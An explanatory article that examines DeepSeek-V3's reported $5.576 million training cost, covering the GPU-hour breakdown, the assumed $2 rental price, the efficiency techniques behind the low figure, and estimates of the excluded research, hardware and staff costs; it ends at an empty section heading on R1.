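# DeepSeek-V3's reported $5.576 million training cost

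## The GPU-hours, the assumed price and the caveat in DeepSeek's report

DeepSeek-V3 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI in its trading. According to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), High-Flyer bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, spun DeepSeek off in May 2023 and funded it with its own money. DeepSeek made the trained model free to download and described it in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat other open models on most benchmarks and roughly matched two leading closed models of that year, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It scored well above both on 500 competition mathematics problems, but below both on short factual questions in English.

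DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours. It multiplied those hours by a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour to get $5.576 million, the figure that drew most of the public attention. DeepSeek was in a position to know how many hours it used, but the rental price was an assumption.

A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour, so a thousand processors running for a day use 24,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek used H800s, the version of Nvidia's H100 chip made for China under American export rules. An H800 has about the same computing power as an H100 but exchanges data more slowly with other processors in the same server. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, gives the bandwidth of this connection as 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the H100.

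Text is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and arithmetic in FLOP, which are single operations on ordinary (floating-point) numbers. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so only 37 billion parameters are used to process any one token. Zhao and colleagues put training at about 250 billion FLOP per token.

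### The three stages

DeepSeek divides the final training run, the computation that produced the released model, into three stages. In pre-training, the model learned to predict upcoming tokens in 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Context extension then trained it to handle inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, up from about 4,000 in pre-training. Post-training turned the model into an assistant, first by training it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then by rewarding its better answers (reinforcement learning). The hours and dollars below are DeepSeek's. The rounded shares and running times are calculated from them, assuming all 2,048 GPUs in the cluster worked on each stage.

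| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Share | Time on 2,048 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million | 95.6% | 54 days |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million | 4.3% | 2.4 days |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million | 0.2% | 2.4 hours |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million | 100% | 57 days |

Pre-training accounts for nearly all of the reported cost. DeepSeek says it took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, which comes to 2,664,000 GPU-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens. On 2,048 GPUs, that is 1,301 hours, or about 54 days, consistent with DeepSeek's statement that pre-training took less than two months.

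The rate also agrees with a measurement that DeepSeek published the following year. Zhao and colleagues timed V3's training on 2,048 GPUs to compare two ways of networking the GPUs, and recorded about 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that speed, a trillion tokens take 3.67 days, or almost exactly 180,000 GPU-hours. Both numbers come from DeepSeek, so the match shows only that the company's accounts are consistent.

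The pre-training entry exactly equals a rounded training rate multiplied by a rounded quantity of text, and the rate is that of a cluster running at full speed. DeepSeek seems to have calculated the entry this way rather than adding up logged hours. If so, the entry leaves out any time the cluster lost to broken hardware or restarts. DeepSeek does say that it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model and repeat training from there, which rules out one expensive kind of loss, but it gives no figures for ordinary downtime. Adding 5 percent to pre-training for downtime would raise the total cost by only about $270,000.

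DeepSeek states the GPU-hours for context extension but not the number of tokens, which can be worked out from the training settings. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes two phases of 1,000 steps each, a step being one round of processing a batch of text and adjusting the parameters. Each batch held 1,920 sequences of 32,768 tokens in the first phase and 480 sequences of 131,072 tokens in the second. Either way, a step covers 62.9 million tokens, the same as a full-sized step in pre-training, so the 2,000 steps cover about 126 billion. Dividing the 119,000 GPU-hours by that amount gives roughly 945,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, about five times the pre-training rate. On the whole cluster, a step took an average of about 105 seconds, compared with 20 seconds for a full-sized step in pre-training.

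DeepSeek doesn't explain the difference, but longer sequences are the likely reason. In an operation called attention, the model compares each token with the earlier tokens in its sequence, so the attention work per token grows with the length of the sequence. The rest of the work per token stays the same. Based on the layer sizes DeepSeek lists, attention accounts for about 30 billion of the 250 billion FLOP per token at pre-training length. Sequences eight times as long raise the total to about 470 billion, and those 32 times as long raise it to about 1,200 billion. The average over the two phases is a little more than three times the pre-training figure.

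Number formats may explain the gap between three and five. DeepSeek ran most of the heavy arithmetic in an 8-bit format, which can be up to twice as fast as the usual 16-bit one, but kept attention at higher precision. Assuming attention ran at half the 8-bit speed raises the estimate to about five, although the calculation is so crude that the match could be chance.

The post-training entry of 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000 at DeepSeek's rate, is oddly small for the amount of work DeepSeek describes under that heading. DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on 1.5 million examples, going through them twice. It then ran reinforcement learning on prompts in coding, mathematics, writing, role-play and question answering. The model wrote a group of answers to each prompt, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average.

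The fine-tuning fits easily into 5,000 GPU-hours. At the pre-training rate, those hours would cover about 28 billion tokens, or about 9,000 per pass through an example, and the typical example was probably much shorter. Reinforcement learning is harder to judge because DeepSeek doesn't say how many steps the final model went through or how long its answers were.

DeepSeek also does not say whether the 5,000 hours include preparing the examples. For examples that involve reasoning, it used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train separate expert models for fields such as code and mathematics. It trained them on answers from an internal version of DeepSeek-R1, its model for long step-by-step reasoning, and then selected the best of what they wrote. For other kinds of example, an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote the answers and human annotators checked them. DeepSeek also trained a reward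 model, which scores answers that no fixed rule can check, starting from a fine-tuned copy of V3. None of this work has its own line in the table. The entry is so small that it most likely covers only the last round of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the released model.

### The $2 price

DeepSeek introduces the price of $2 an hour with the word "assuming" and never claimed to have paid anyone that rate. A few lines earlier, it refers to "our cluster with 2048 H800 GPUs". The German technology site heise rightly called the rate hypothetical in its news story *DeepSeek*. The total is the number of GPU-hours multiplied by the price, so the same run would come to $4.18 million at $1.50 an hour and $8.36 million at $3.

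DeepSeek's assumed $2 an hour can be compared only roughly with market rents, because the research firm SemiAnalysis tracks the H100 but not the H800. The H800 might have rented for less because of its slower links, or for more because of scarcity in China. The price history that accompanies SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists one-year H100 contracts at $1.90 to $2.10 an hour in the last quarter of 2024, and DeepSeek's assumption is the midpoint of that range. Renting on demand, with no commitment, cost $2.85 to $3.15. The firm's composite index, which gives extra weight to the largest cloud companies, stood at $3.91.

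So $2 per GPU-hour was a normal price for a customer who signed up for a year, but the final training run lasted about two months. Most GPU rental by value happens under contracts, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), and short-term rental is in many cases leftover capacity. Someone who wanted 2,048 GPUs for only eight weeks would probably have paid more than $2.

Rental prices have changed since then. SemiAnalysis found that one-year H100 contracts fell to about $1.70 an hour in October 2025, then rose back to $2.35 by March 2026 as demand for AI services exceeded the supply of chips. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two prices for mid-October 2026: $2.74 on an index of completed rentals, and a median advertised rate of $3.53. At these prices, V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours would cost the following amounts.

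| H100 rental price | Per GPU-hour | Total for V3's GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, late 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $5.30–5.85 million |
| On demand, late 2024 | $2.85–3.15 | $7.95–8.78 million |
| Composite index, late 2024 | $3.91 | $10.90 million |
| One-year contract, April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $5.85–7.53 million |
| Completed rentals, October 2026 | $2.74 | $7.64 million |
| Median advertised rate, October 2026 | $3.53 | $9.84 million |

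Even the highest of these prices is less than twice the one DeepSeek assumed. A different rental price could raise the total from $5.6 million to $8 million or $11 million, but not to $100 million, so a dispute on that scale has to be about the number of hours or which costs to count.

Owning GPUs also involves different costs from renting them, and DeepSeek appears to have owned its GPUs. Patel and colleagues, who write for SemiAnalysis, say that it mostly runs its own data centres. An owner buys the servers and network up front, then pays for electricity, buildings, repairs and technicians for as long as the machines run. The owner's cost per GPU-hour is the purchase price divided by the hours of useful work the chip does in its life, plus the running costs of that hour. If the chips stand idle half the time, the purchase cost per useful hour doubles. A renter pays nothing for idle hours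 outside the contract, but the rent has to cover the provider's idle time and profit.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that the type of network they used costs about $4,390 per connection. At one connection per GPU, a network for 2,048 GPUs would cost roughly $9 million, which is more than the reported $5.576 million and does not include the GPUs themselves. This does not make the reported figure wrong, because the network will serve other work for years and V3 should bear only about two months of its cost. Charging $2 per GPU-hour is a reasonable way to assign V3 its share, but it does not measure how much money a company needs before it can start such a run.

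### The caveat

DeepSeek stated the figure's main limit in the sentence directly after the total. The costs "include only the official training of DeepSeek-V3" and exclude those "associated with prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment trains models with and without one feature to measure that feature's effect. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes several experiments of the kind excluded. To test multi-token prediction, in which the model learns to predict a further token as well as the next one, DeepSeek trained a pair of models with 15.7 billion parameters on 1.33 trillion tokens each, and a pair with about 229 billion parameters on 540 billion tokens each.

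The caveat clearly excludes experiments, but DeepSeek does not define "official training", so it is unclear whether the term covers the expert models used to produce the post-training examples. The caveat mentions only research and experiments, but the total also omits salaries, the gathering and cleaning of text, and annotators' pay, because it is just GPU-hours multiplied by a rental price.

The paper's abstract gives 2.788 million GPU-hours for V3's "full training", meaning all three stages of the final training run. It includes neither the dollar figure nor the caveat, so a reader could easily miss them.

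## The case that efficient design explains the low figure

V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours is low for a model as capable as it is, even allowing for what the figure leaves out. Meta used about eleven times as many to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model of 2024, and V3 outscored that model on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* attributes the low figure to the joint design of the model, the training software and the hardware set-up.

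Some of the design techniques credited with the low figure reduce the arithmetic or help the GPUs do it faster, while others improve the model without saving any GPU hours.

| Technique | What it does | Effect on GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Uses 37 billion of 671 billion parameters per token | Cuts the arithmetic to about a eleventh of Llama 3.1 405B's |
| Load balancing | Spreads tokens evenly over the experts | Prevents waiting; DeepSeek's version mainly improves the result |
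| FP8 | Does most of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers | Speeds up the arithmetic, at most twofold |
| DualPipe and the four-server limit | Move data while the GPUs calculate, and move less of it | Avoid a slowdown of up to twofold |
| Multi-token prediction | Trains the model to predict a further token | Adds a little arithmetic; improves the result |

### Mixture of experts

V3 is a stack of 61 layers. Each contains an attention operation followed by a feed-forward network, which processes every token separately. In a dense model such as Llama 3.1 405B, each token passes through the whole feed-forward network. In all but V3's first three layers, DeepSeek replaced this network with 257 small ones, called experts. Every token goes through one shared expert. A component called the router scores the other 256 for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. The model then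 adds up the experts' outputs, giving more weight to routed experts with higher scores.

Judging by the layer sizes DeepSeek lists, the experts hold about 656 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, but each token uses only about 23 billion of those. Attention and the other parts bring the total used per token to 37 billion.

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Making the prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about twice as much again. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses this standard approximation and counts only the activated parameters of MoE models. For the two pre-training runs it gives:

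- V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion tokens ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) also reports 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for Llama, so Llama needed about 11.5 times as much arithmetic as V3. Llama's larger number of activated parameters accounts for a factor of 10.9, and its slightly larger amount of training text for only 1.05.

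The two models' GPU-hours differ by almost the same factor as their training compute. Meta's model card, reproduced in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, lists 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B. That is 11.6 times DeepSeek-V3's 2.664 million hours of pre-training, or 11.1 times its total for all three training stages. Both runs averaged about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour. Neither company published this comparison, which is calculated from their figures.

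Sparsity, the use of only a few experts per token, accounts for almost the whole gap in GPU-hours between V3 and Meta's model. Even with FP8 and its work on communication, DeepSeek did not get noticeably more arithmetic out of each GPU-hour than Meta got with a simpler model. But a sparse model has to move a lot of data between chips, and DeepSeek's chips had slower links than Meta's, so without these measures V3 would have needed more GPU-hours for the same arithmetic.

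The match is a little less exact than it looks, partly because the rule of 6 FLOP ignores the part of attention that grows with sequence length. With the per-token figures that Zhao and colleagues give, 250 billion FLOP for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama, the ratio of total arithmetic falls to about 10.3, and V3's GPUs did about 12 percent more arithmetic per hour than Llama's. Meta's total may also include time lost to faults, which DeepSeek's pre-training entry seems to leave out. With either adjustment, the main factor is still the smaller amount of arithmetic V3 required.

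Other observers noticed the gap as soon as DeepSeek published its paper. Simon Willison, in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who put it at "~11X less compute". The blog post *DeepSeek V3 & R1 Demystified* uses a similar formula and also gives mixture of experts as the main reason for the low cost.

Training with less arithmetic is more efficient only if the resulting model is as good as one trained with more. A dense model with 37 billion parameters, trained on the same text, would have needed about as much arithmetic as V3 and would almost certainly have been much weaker. DeepSeek tested V3 against Llama 3.1 405B before post-training, using the same procedure for both. V3 scored 87.1 against 84.4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, and 61.6 against 49.0 on competition mathematics. Llama was ahead on some reading-comprehension tests and slightly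 better at predicting ordinary text. On this evidence V3 was at least as good as Llama overall, though DeepSeek ran the tests itself.

Sparsity may not be the only reason V3 could match Llama with so little arithmetic. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B is a dense model trained on 18 trillion tokens, which works out at about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of Llama's total and only about 2.4 times V3's. In DeepSeek's tests, Qwen still beat Llama on MMLU and mathematics, although it fell well behind on trivia. Llama 3.1 405B evidently used more arithmetic than some of its scores required, so part of the elevenfold gap between Llama and V3 may reflect better training text or methods rather than the use of experts.

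Meta's Llama team chose a dense design over mixture of experts "to maximize training stability", accepting more arithmetic in return for a simpler training process. DeepSeek used mixture of experts and had to deal with the complications it added to training.

### Keeping the experts evenly loaded

Without load balancing, a router may send most tokens to a few experts. DeepSeek spread each layer's routed experts over 64 GPUs, so the GPUs holding those few experts would have too much work while the others sat idle. The experts that received few tokens would also learn little.

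Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text. To prevent uneven use of the experts, developers usually add a penalty for it, called an auxiliary loss. If the penalty is too strong, it makes the model worse, because the router sends tokens to less suitable experts to balance their use.

DeepSeek relied mainly on a different method, which gives each routed expert a bias, a number added to its score when the router picks the top eight. After each training step, the software lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises the bias of every underloaded one by the same amount. The bias affects only which experts the router picks, and the weight given to an expert's output still depends on the original score. DeepSeek also kept a very small auxiliary loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a single sequence.

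DeepSeek trained models of 15.7 billion and about 229 billion parameters with each method. The bias method did better on most benchmarks. At the larger size, it raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 70.7 to 74.5, and the score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, from 40.2 to 46.3. It lowered the score on MMLU from 68.3 to 67.2.

A further experiment suggests that the gain came from balancing the load over a whole batch rather than from the bias itself. The auxiliary loss in the original comparison balanced the load within each sequence, whereas the bias method balances it over a batch, so DeepSeek also tested an auxiliary loss that works over a batch. In models with 1 billion parameters, the loss on held-out text was 2.258 with balancing by sequence and 2.253 with either batch-wide method. In models with 3 billion parameters, the figures were 2.085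 and 2.080. Batch-wide balancing seems to help because it lets a sequence of program code, for example, make heavy use of the experts that suit code.

Some form of load balancing was essential to keep V3's training fast, but the new method may deserve only limited credit, because an older kind of penalty, applied more loosely, would apparently have worked as well.

### Arithmetic with 8-bit numbers

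V3's training used the 8-bit format FP8 for most of its matrix multiplications, instead of the usual 16-bit format, BF16. The chip can run these multiplications at most twice as fast in FP8. NVIDIA gives the H100's theoretical peak as 1,979 trillion FLOP a second in FP8 and 989 trillion in BF16. FP8 also halves the data that GPUs send when they pass tokens to the experts.

The difficulty is that DeepSeek's 8-bit format covers a narrow range and rounds coarsely, because it has only one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the digits. The usual remedy is to scale a whole matrix by one factor so that its largest value just fits. A single unusually large value then pushes the others towards zero, where they lose most of their precision.

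DeepSeek used many scaling factors instead of one. Activations, the intermediate values the model calculates, have one factor for every 128 values of a single token (a 1×128 tile). Weights, the parameters in the matrices, have one factor for each 128×128 block. An outlier then affects only the values in its own tile or block.

The chip was a second source of error. Multiplying matrices means adding up long series of products, and engineers normally keep the running total in 32 bits. DeepSeek found that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits when it multiplies FP8 numbers. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2 percent. To fix this, DeepSeek moved the partial total to another part of the chip after every 128 products and added these totals together there in 32 bits. The software applies the scaling factors at the same point, so the finer scaling adds little work. Zhao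 and colleagues acknowledge that moving the totals still reduces efficiency somewhat.

DeepSeek compared FP8 training with BF16 training at two model sizes, about 16 billion and about 230 billion parameters. At both sizes, the FP8 model's loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the BF16 model's, a difference DeepSeek considers within the random variation between training runs. It did not repeat the comparison at V3's full size.

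Another experiment shows how little room for error there was. DeepSeek tried the coarser 128×128 blocks on activation gradients, the values that training passes backwards through the layers to work out how the parameters should change. Training diverged, or broke down, for a model with about 16 billion parameters trained on about 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek hypothesizes that these gradients differ greatly from token to token, so a block covering 128 tokens mixes very large values with very small ones.

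These tests measured accuracy. DeepSeek calls the doubling of speed theoretical and doesn't report timings for the same model in both formats, so the actual saving in GPU-hours is unknown. The saving must be less than half, because attention and some other operations stayed at higher precision.

Zhao and colleagues say that no large open model had used FP8 in training before V3. But according to Patel and colleagues, leading American labs had been training in FP8 "for some time". If so, FP8 gave DeepSeek an advantage over other open models, but not over the closed models that the press often compared with V3.

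### Moving data between GPUs

Each layer's experts are spread across 64 GPUs in eight servers, so a token's data has to travel to the GPUs that hold its experts, and the results have to travel back. This happens in every layer with experts, both in the forward pass, when the model makes its predictions, and in the backward pass, when training works out how to adjust the model. DeepSeek estimates that the transfers took about as long as the calculations, so if the GPUs had done one and then the other, they would have spent about half their time waiting for data.

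DeepSeek used a schedule called DualPipe, which pairs the forward pass of one small batch with the backward pass of another. A GPU computes for one batch while the data for the other is in transit. If the overlap were perfect, the transfers would add no time to training, and DeepSeek says it came close to that.

DualPipe also reduces the time GPUs spend waiting for work. DeepSeek divided V3's layers into 16 stages on different GPUs, and batches pass through them as on an assembly line. Some GPUs sit idle while the line fills and empties. DualPipe shortens these idle periods by feeding in batches from both ends, but the GPUs must then hold two copies of the model's parameters. Zhao and colleagues measured about 2 seconds of this idle time in a training step of just under 20 seconds.

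DeepSeek also reduced the amount of traffic between servers. Connections within a server are three to four times as fast as those between servers, so the router may choose experts for each token on at most four of the eight servers. The token crosses the slow network once for each server and then travels over the fast links to the right GPUs. Eight experts picked at random would sit on about 5.3 servers on average, so the limit cuts slow traffic by roughly a quarter compared with random routing, and by half when the experts would otherwise be spread across all eight servers.

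DeepSeek still had to reserve 20 of the 132 processor units on each H800 for the transfers, which left about 15 percent fewer for arithmetic. It considers this a significant drawback and asks chipmakers to build separate hardware for the job. But if the transfers and calculations had taken turns instead of overlapping, pre-training might have needed about 5.3 million GPU-hours instead of 2.7 million. That would still have been less than a fifth of Llama's total, which again shows how much of the reduction comes from the sparse design.

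Some of this engineering was a response to the export rules. Meta split individual matrices among the eight GPUs of a server, which requires the GPUs to constantly exchange partial results. DeepSeek avoided this method in training because the H800's links within a server are too slow, so it had to save memory in other ways to make V3 fit.

### Multi-token prediction

Multi-token prediction improved V3 without shortening its training run. DeepSeek added a module, mainly one extra layer, that predicts the token after next at each position in a text. The module combines the main model's internal representation of the text so far with the actual next token. Its errors count towards the loss with a weight of 0.3 for the first 10 trillion tokens and 0.1 for the rest. The idea is that the model learns more from each position and may come to plan further ahead.

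DeepSeek tested this at two model sizes and removed the module before evaluation so that the compared models were the same size. The table shows some of the scores.

| Benchmark | 15.7B, without | 15.7B, with | 229B, without | 229B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 20.7 | 26.8 | 44.5 | 53.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 25.4 | 31.4 | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 10.7 | 12.6 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
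| DROP (reading comprehension) | 39.2 | 41.3 | 68.5 | 70.6 |
| NaturalQuestions (facts) | 22.7 | 22.3 | 27.2 | 28.5 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 50.0 | 53.3 | 67.5 | 66.6 |

Most scores rose, but unevenly. The most striking gain was 9.2 points on HumanEval in the large model, but the test has only 164 problems, so this means about 15 more solved. MMLU rose by 3.3 points in the small model and fell by 0.9 in the large one. Ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed at either size. With only one model for each condition, it is hard to tell how much of the smaller differences is due to chance.

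Judging by the layer sizes, the extra module adds about 4 percent to the arithmetic per token, so training on the same amount of text takes slightly more GPU-hours. Patel and colleagues still count it among the innovations that gave better performance with less compute. That makes sense if reaching the same quality without the module would take a larger model or more text, but DeepSeek did not measure how much extra training the module replaces.

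After training, the module can also propose a second token for the main model to check, which makes V3 generate text about 1.8 times as fast. Multi-head latent attention, another technique often cited to explain DeepSeek's low costs, likewise saves money mainly when people use the model. It cuts the memory needed for each token of a conversation to about 70 kilobytes, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B.

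## The case that the figure is a small part of what the model cost

DeepSeek had to invent and test the techniques that made V3's final training run cheap, and the $5.576 million excludes that work. Critics of the figure mostly accept the reported GPU-hours but object to treating their price as the cost of creating the model.

Nathan Lambert, who works on open language models at the American research institute Ai2, made this argument soon after V3's release, in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. He called it deceptive to price a model by what it would cost to rent the GPUs for its final training run at market rates. At the end of January 2025, Patel and colleagues compared treating the figure as the model's full cost to mistaking one part of a product's bill of materials for the cost of the whole product.

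The total leaves out:

- **Experiments**, including the ones that failed.
- **Earlier models.** V3 takes its attention and expert designs from DeepSeek-V2, and an internal version of R1 supplied some of its post-training data.
- **Data.** DeepSeek had to collect and clean the training text, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* credits about 30 people with annotating data.
- **Staff.** Lambert counted 139 technical authors on the report and thought that staff could easily cost more than $10 million a year. That is about twice the reported training cost, although the same people also worked on other models.
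- **Hardware** beyond the hours V3 used.

Some critics also misstate what the figure covers. Patel and colleagues attribute the whole amount to pre-training, and later news stories repeated the mistake, but $248,000 of it pays for context extension and post-training. Although the error is small in dollars, it suggests that the figure leaves out post-training altogether, when DeepSeek counted the last part of it.

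### A minimum from the published experiments

DeepSeek's report gives enough detail to estimate a minimum cost for its experiments. DeepSeek trained full models for each of its comparisons of multi-token prediction, load balancing and number formats. The larger test models were nearly as big as DeepSeek-V2, the company's previous flagship.

DeepSeek published no total for these runs. The estimates below use the rule of 6 FLOP per activated parameter per token. DeepSeek gives only the total size of the models in the number-format comparison, so the estimates assume that these models had as many activated parameters as the others.

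| Comparison | Models | Activated parameters | Tokens per model | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-token prediction | 2 | 2.4 billion | 1.33 trillion | 0.4 × 10²³ |
| Multi-token prediction | 2 | 20.9 billion | 540 billion | 1.4 × 10²³ |
| Load balancing | 2 | 2.4 billion | 1.33 trillion | 0.4 × 10²³ |
| Load balancing | 2 | 20.9 billion | 578 billion | 1.4 × 10²³ |
| FP8 against BF16 | 2 | 2.4 billion | 1.33 trillion | 0.4 × 10²³ |
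| FP8 against BF16 | 2 | 20.9 billion | 900 billion | 2.3 × 10²³ |
| Total | 12 | | | 6.2 × 10²³ |

The test runs used 19 percent as much compute as V3's pre-training, which took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If they did as many FLOP per GPU-hour as the main run, they took about 500,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1 million at the price DeepSeek used.

The amount could be lower if DeepSeek used one model in several comparisons. The eight models in the first two comparisons all have different test scores, so they were probably separate runs, but the number-format comparison may have reused some of them. If DeepSeek reused models as much as the run lengths allow, the total falls to about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or $700,000. The amount could also be higher, because 16-bit training is slower and small runs tend to use GPUs less efficiently.

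DeepSeek mentions a few other tests. One, a run that diverged when it used coarser scaling for gradients, would add less than 1 percent to the total. DeepSeek gives no token counts for its load-balancing tests on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

So experiments added at least about a million dollars. The true total must be well above that, because a technical report presents only the few comparisons that support its final design. DeepSeek also had to choose the number of experts, the mix of training text, the learning rate and much else, and it published no tests of most of these choices.

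### Estimates of all the experiments

Lambert estimated that the pre-training experiments for V3 used two to four times the compute DeepSeek reported. At $2 per GPU-hour, the experiments would have cost $11 million to $22 million, or $17 million to $28 million including the final run.

Lambert argues from common practice. Developers test ideas on small models and use scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and the amount of training text, to predict which will work in a large one. Lambert describes thousands of runs on models of 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, some on as many as a trillion tokens, and says DeepSeek surely did the same. In his own post-training work, his team fine-tuned about 1,000 models before settling on a method for Tülu 3, and only one of those runs would appear in a table like DeepSeek's.

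Lambert's estimate is an experienced developer's judgement and uses no data from DeepSeek. Even the low end of the range implies a lot of experimenting. Training a thousand models of 3 billion parameters on 370 billion tokens each would take about 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the compute used for V3's pre-training. If most of DeepSeek's test runs were much shorter than that, the estimate is too high.

After a reader pointed out that DeepSeek itself had stated the exclusion, Lambert added a note to the article explaining that his criticism was mostly aimed at the public's reaction to the figure. He and DeepSeek agree on what the figure covers.

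Better evidence on research spending came in January 2026, when the Chinese AI companies MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose how much they spent on computing for research and development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study by Denain and Wu (2026) for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, compares those amounts with the cost of the companies' final training runs.

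The companies did not disclose the cost of individual runs, so Denain and Wu estimated it from the training compute of each released model:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per GPU-hour × utilisation) × price per GPU-hour

Denain and Wu assumed H800 chips, a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour and, for pre-training, a utilisation of 15 to 35 percent. Utilisation is the useful arithmetic a chip performs as a share of its theoretical maximum. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from ranges like these. Companies pay for research some months before a model comes out, so Denain and Wu matched each year of spending with the models released in the 12 months starting one quarter later. The result for OpenAI comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

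| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |

The shares are uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without MiniMax's video models, its share would be 12.2 percent, but that is too low because the total still includes research spending on those models. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers only computing bought from other companies. Denain and Wu point out that experiments waste more GPU time than final runs, so final runs account for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending.

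The study did not include DeepSeek, but if V3's final run made up a similar share of the company's research computing, that computing would have cost between $25 million and $58 million in total. This estimate is rough because the shares describe a year's work on all of a company's models, including some it never released. Lambert's range implies a share of 20 to 33 percent, so his estimate of the total is on the low side compared with the one based on these companies. Both methods suggest that the computing needed to develop V3 cost tens of millions of dollars.

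### DeepSeek's hardware

The largest sums in the debate are for hardware. Patel and colleagues believe DeepSeek has access to about 50,000 Hopper GPUs, the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H100 and the versions made for China. They think these include about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They estimate that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion in total, and that operating them costs $944 million. These figures are a research firm's estimates and were not disclosed by DeepSeek.

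Both sums cover more than the cost of V3. Servers last for years, and Patel and colleagues say DeepSeek shares its GPUs with the hedge fund High-Flyer. The two companies use them for trading, research, training other models and answering users. Running 50,000 GPUs for a year provides 438 million GPU-hours, and V3's final training run used 0.6 percent of that.

Answering users takes a lot of hardware by itself. According to The News' *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential*, DeepSeek put the daily cost of running V3 and R1 for users at $87,072, again assuming $2 per H800 hour. That equals about 1,800 GPUs running around the clock, nearly as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. At that rate, serving users would cost as much as V3's reported training every 64 days.

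The estimates by Patel and colleagues are compatible with DeepSeek's figure. If the $1.6 billion and the $944 million together cover four years of constant use of 50,000 GPUs, each GPU-hour costs about $1.45, and V3's hours cost about $4 million. If the GPUs are idle half the time, V3's hours would cost about $8 million. Patel and colleagues list the cost of owning the hardware among the things DeepSeek left out, but a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour already includes a share of that cost. Adding the full price of the servers to the $5.576 million would count that share twice.

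The size of the fleet matters more for the experiments it made possible. With 10,000 H800s, DeepSeek could have run all the experiments in Lambert's estimate in 23 to 46 days. A company could have repeated the final run by renting 2,048 GPUs for two months, but only if it already knew what to train.

### DeepSeek's spending in 2025 and 2026

In August 2026, The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* reported figures for DeepSeek's spending, citing people with knowledge of the company's finances. According to 凤凰网's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026), a Chinese account of that report, DeepSeek spent about 1.2 billion yuan (roughly $170 million) on AI infrastructure in 2025 and about 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) in the first seven months of 2026. These amounts cover rented servers and purchases of chips and other computing equipment. DeepSeek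 had not responded to a request for comment.

Both periods fall after V3's release, so neither amount is part of its cost. The money went towards later models, a growing number of users and equipment that DeepSeek will use for years. But the figures show roughly what it costs to stay in the business. Even in 2025, before the steep rise, DeepSeek's infrastructure spending was about 30 times V3's reported training cost.

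Lambert's estimate that DeepSeek costs about $500 million a year to run looks too high, unless High-Flyer carried a large part of the costs on its own books. 凤凰网 reports that DeepSeek had a net loss of 935 million yuan in 2025. DeepSeek's revenue that year was only about a tenth of the 475 million yuan it earned in the following seven months, so its expenses were probably close to a billion yuan, or about $140 million.

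### R1 and the $294,000

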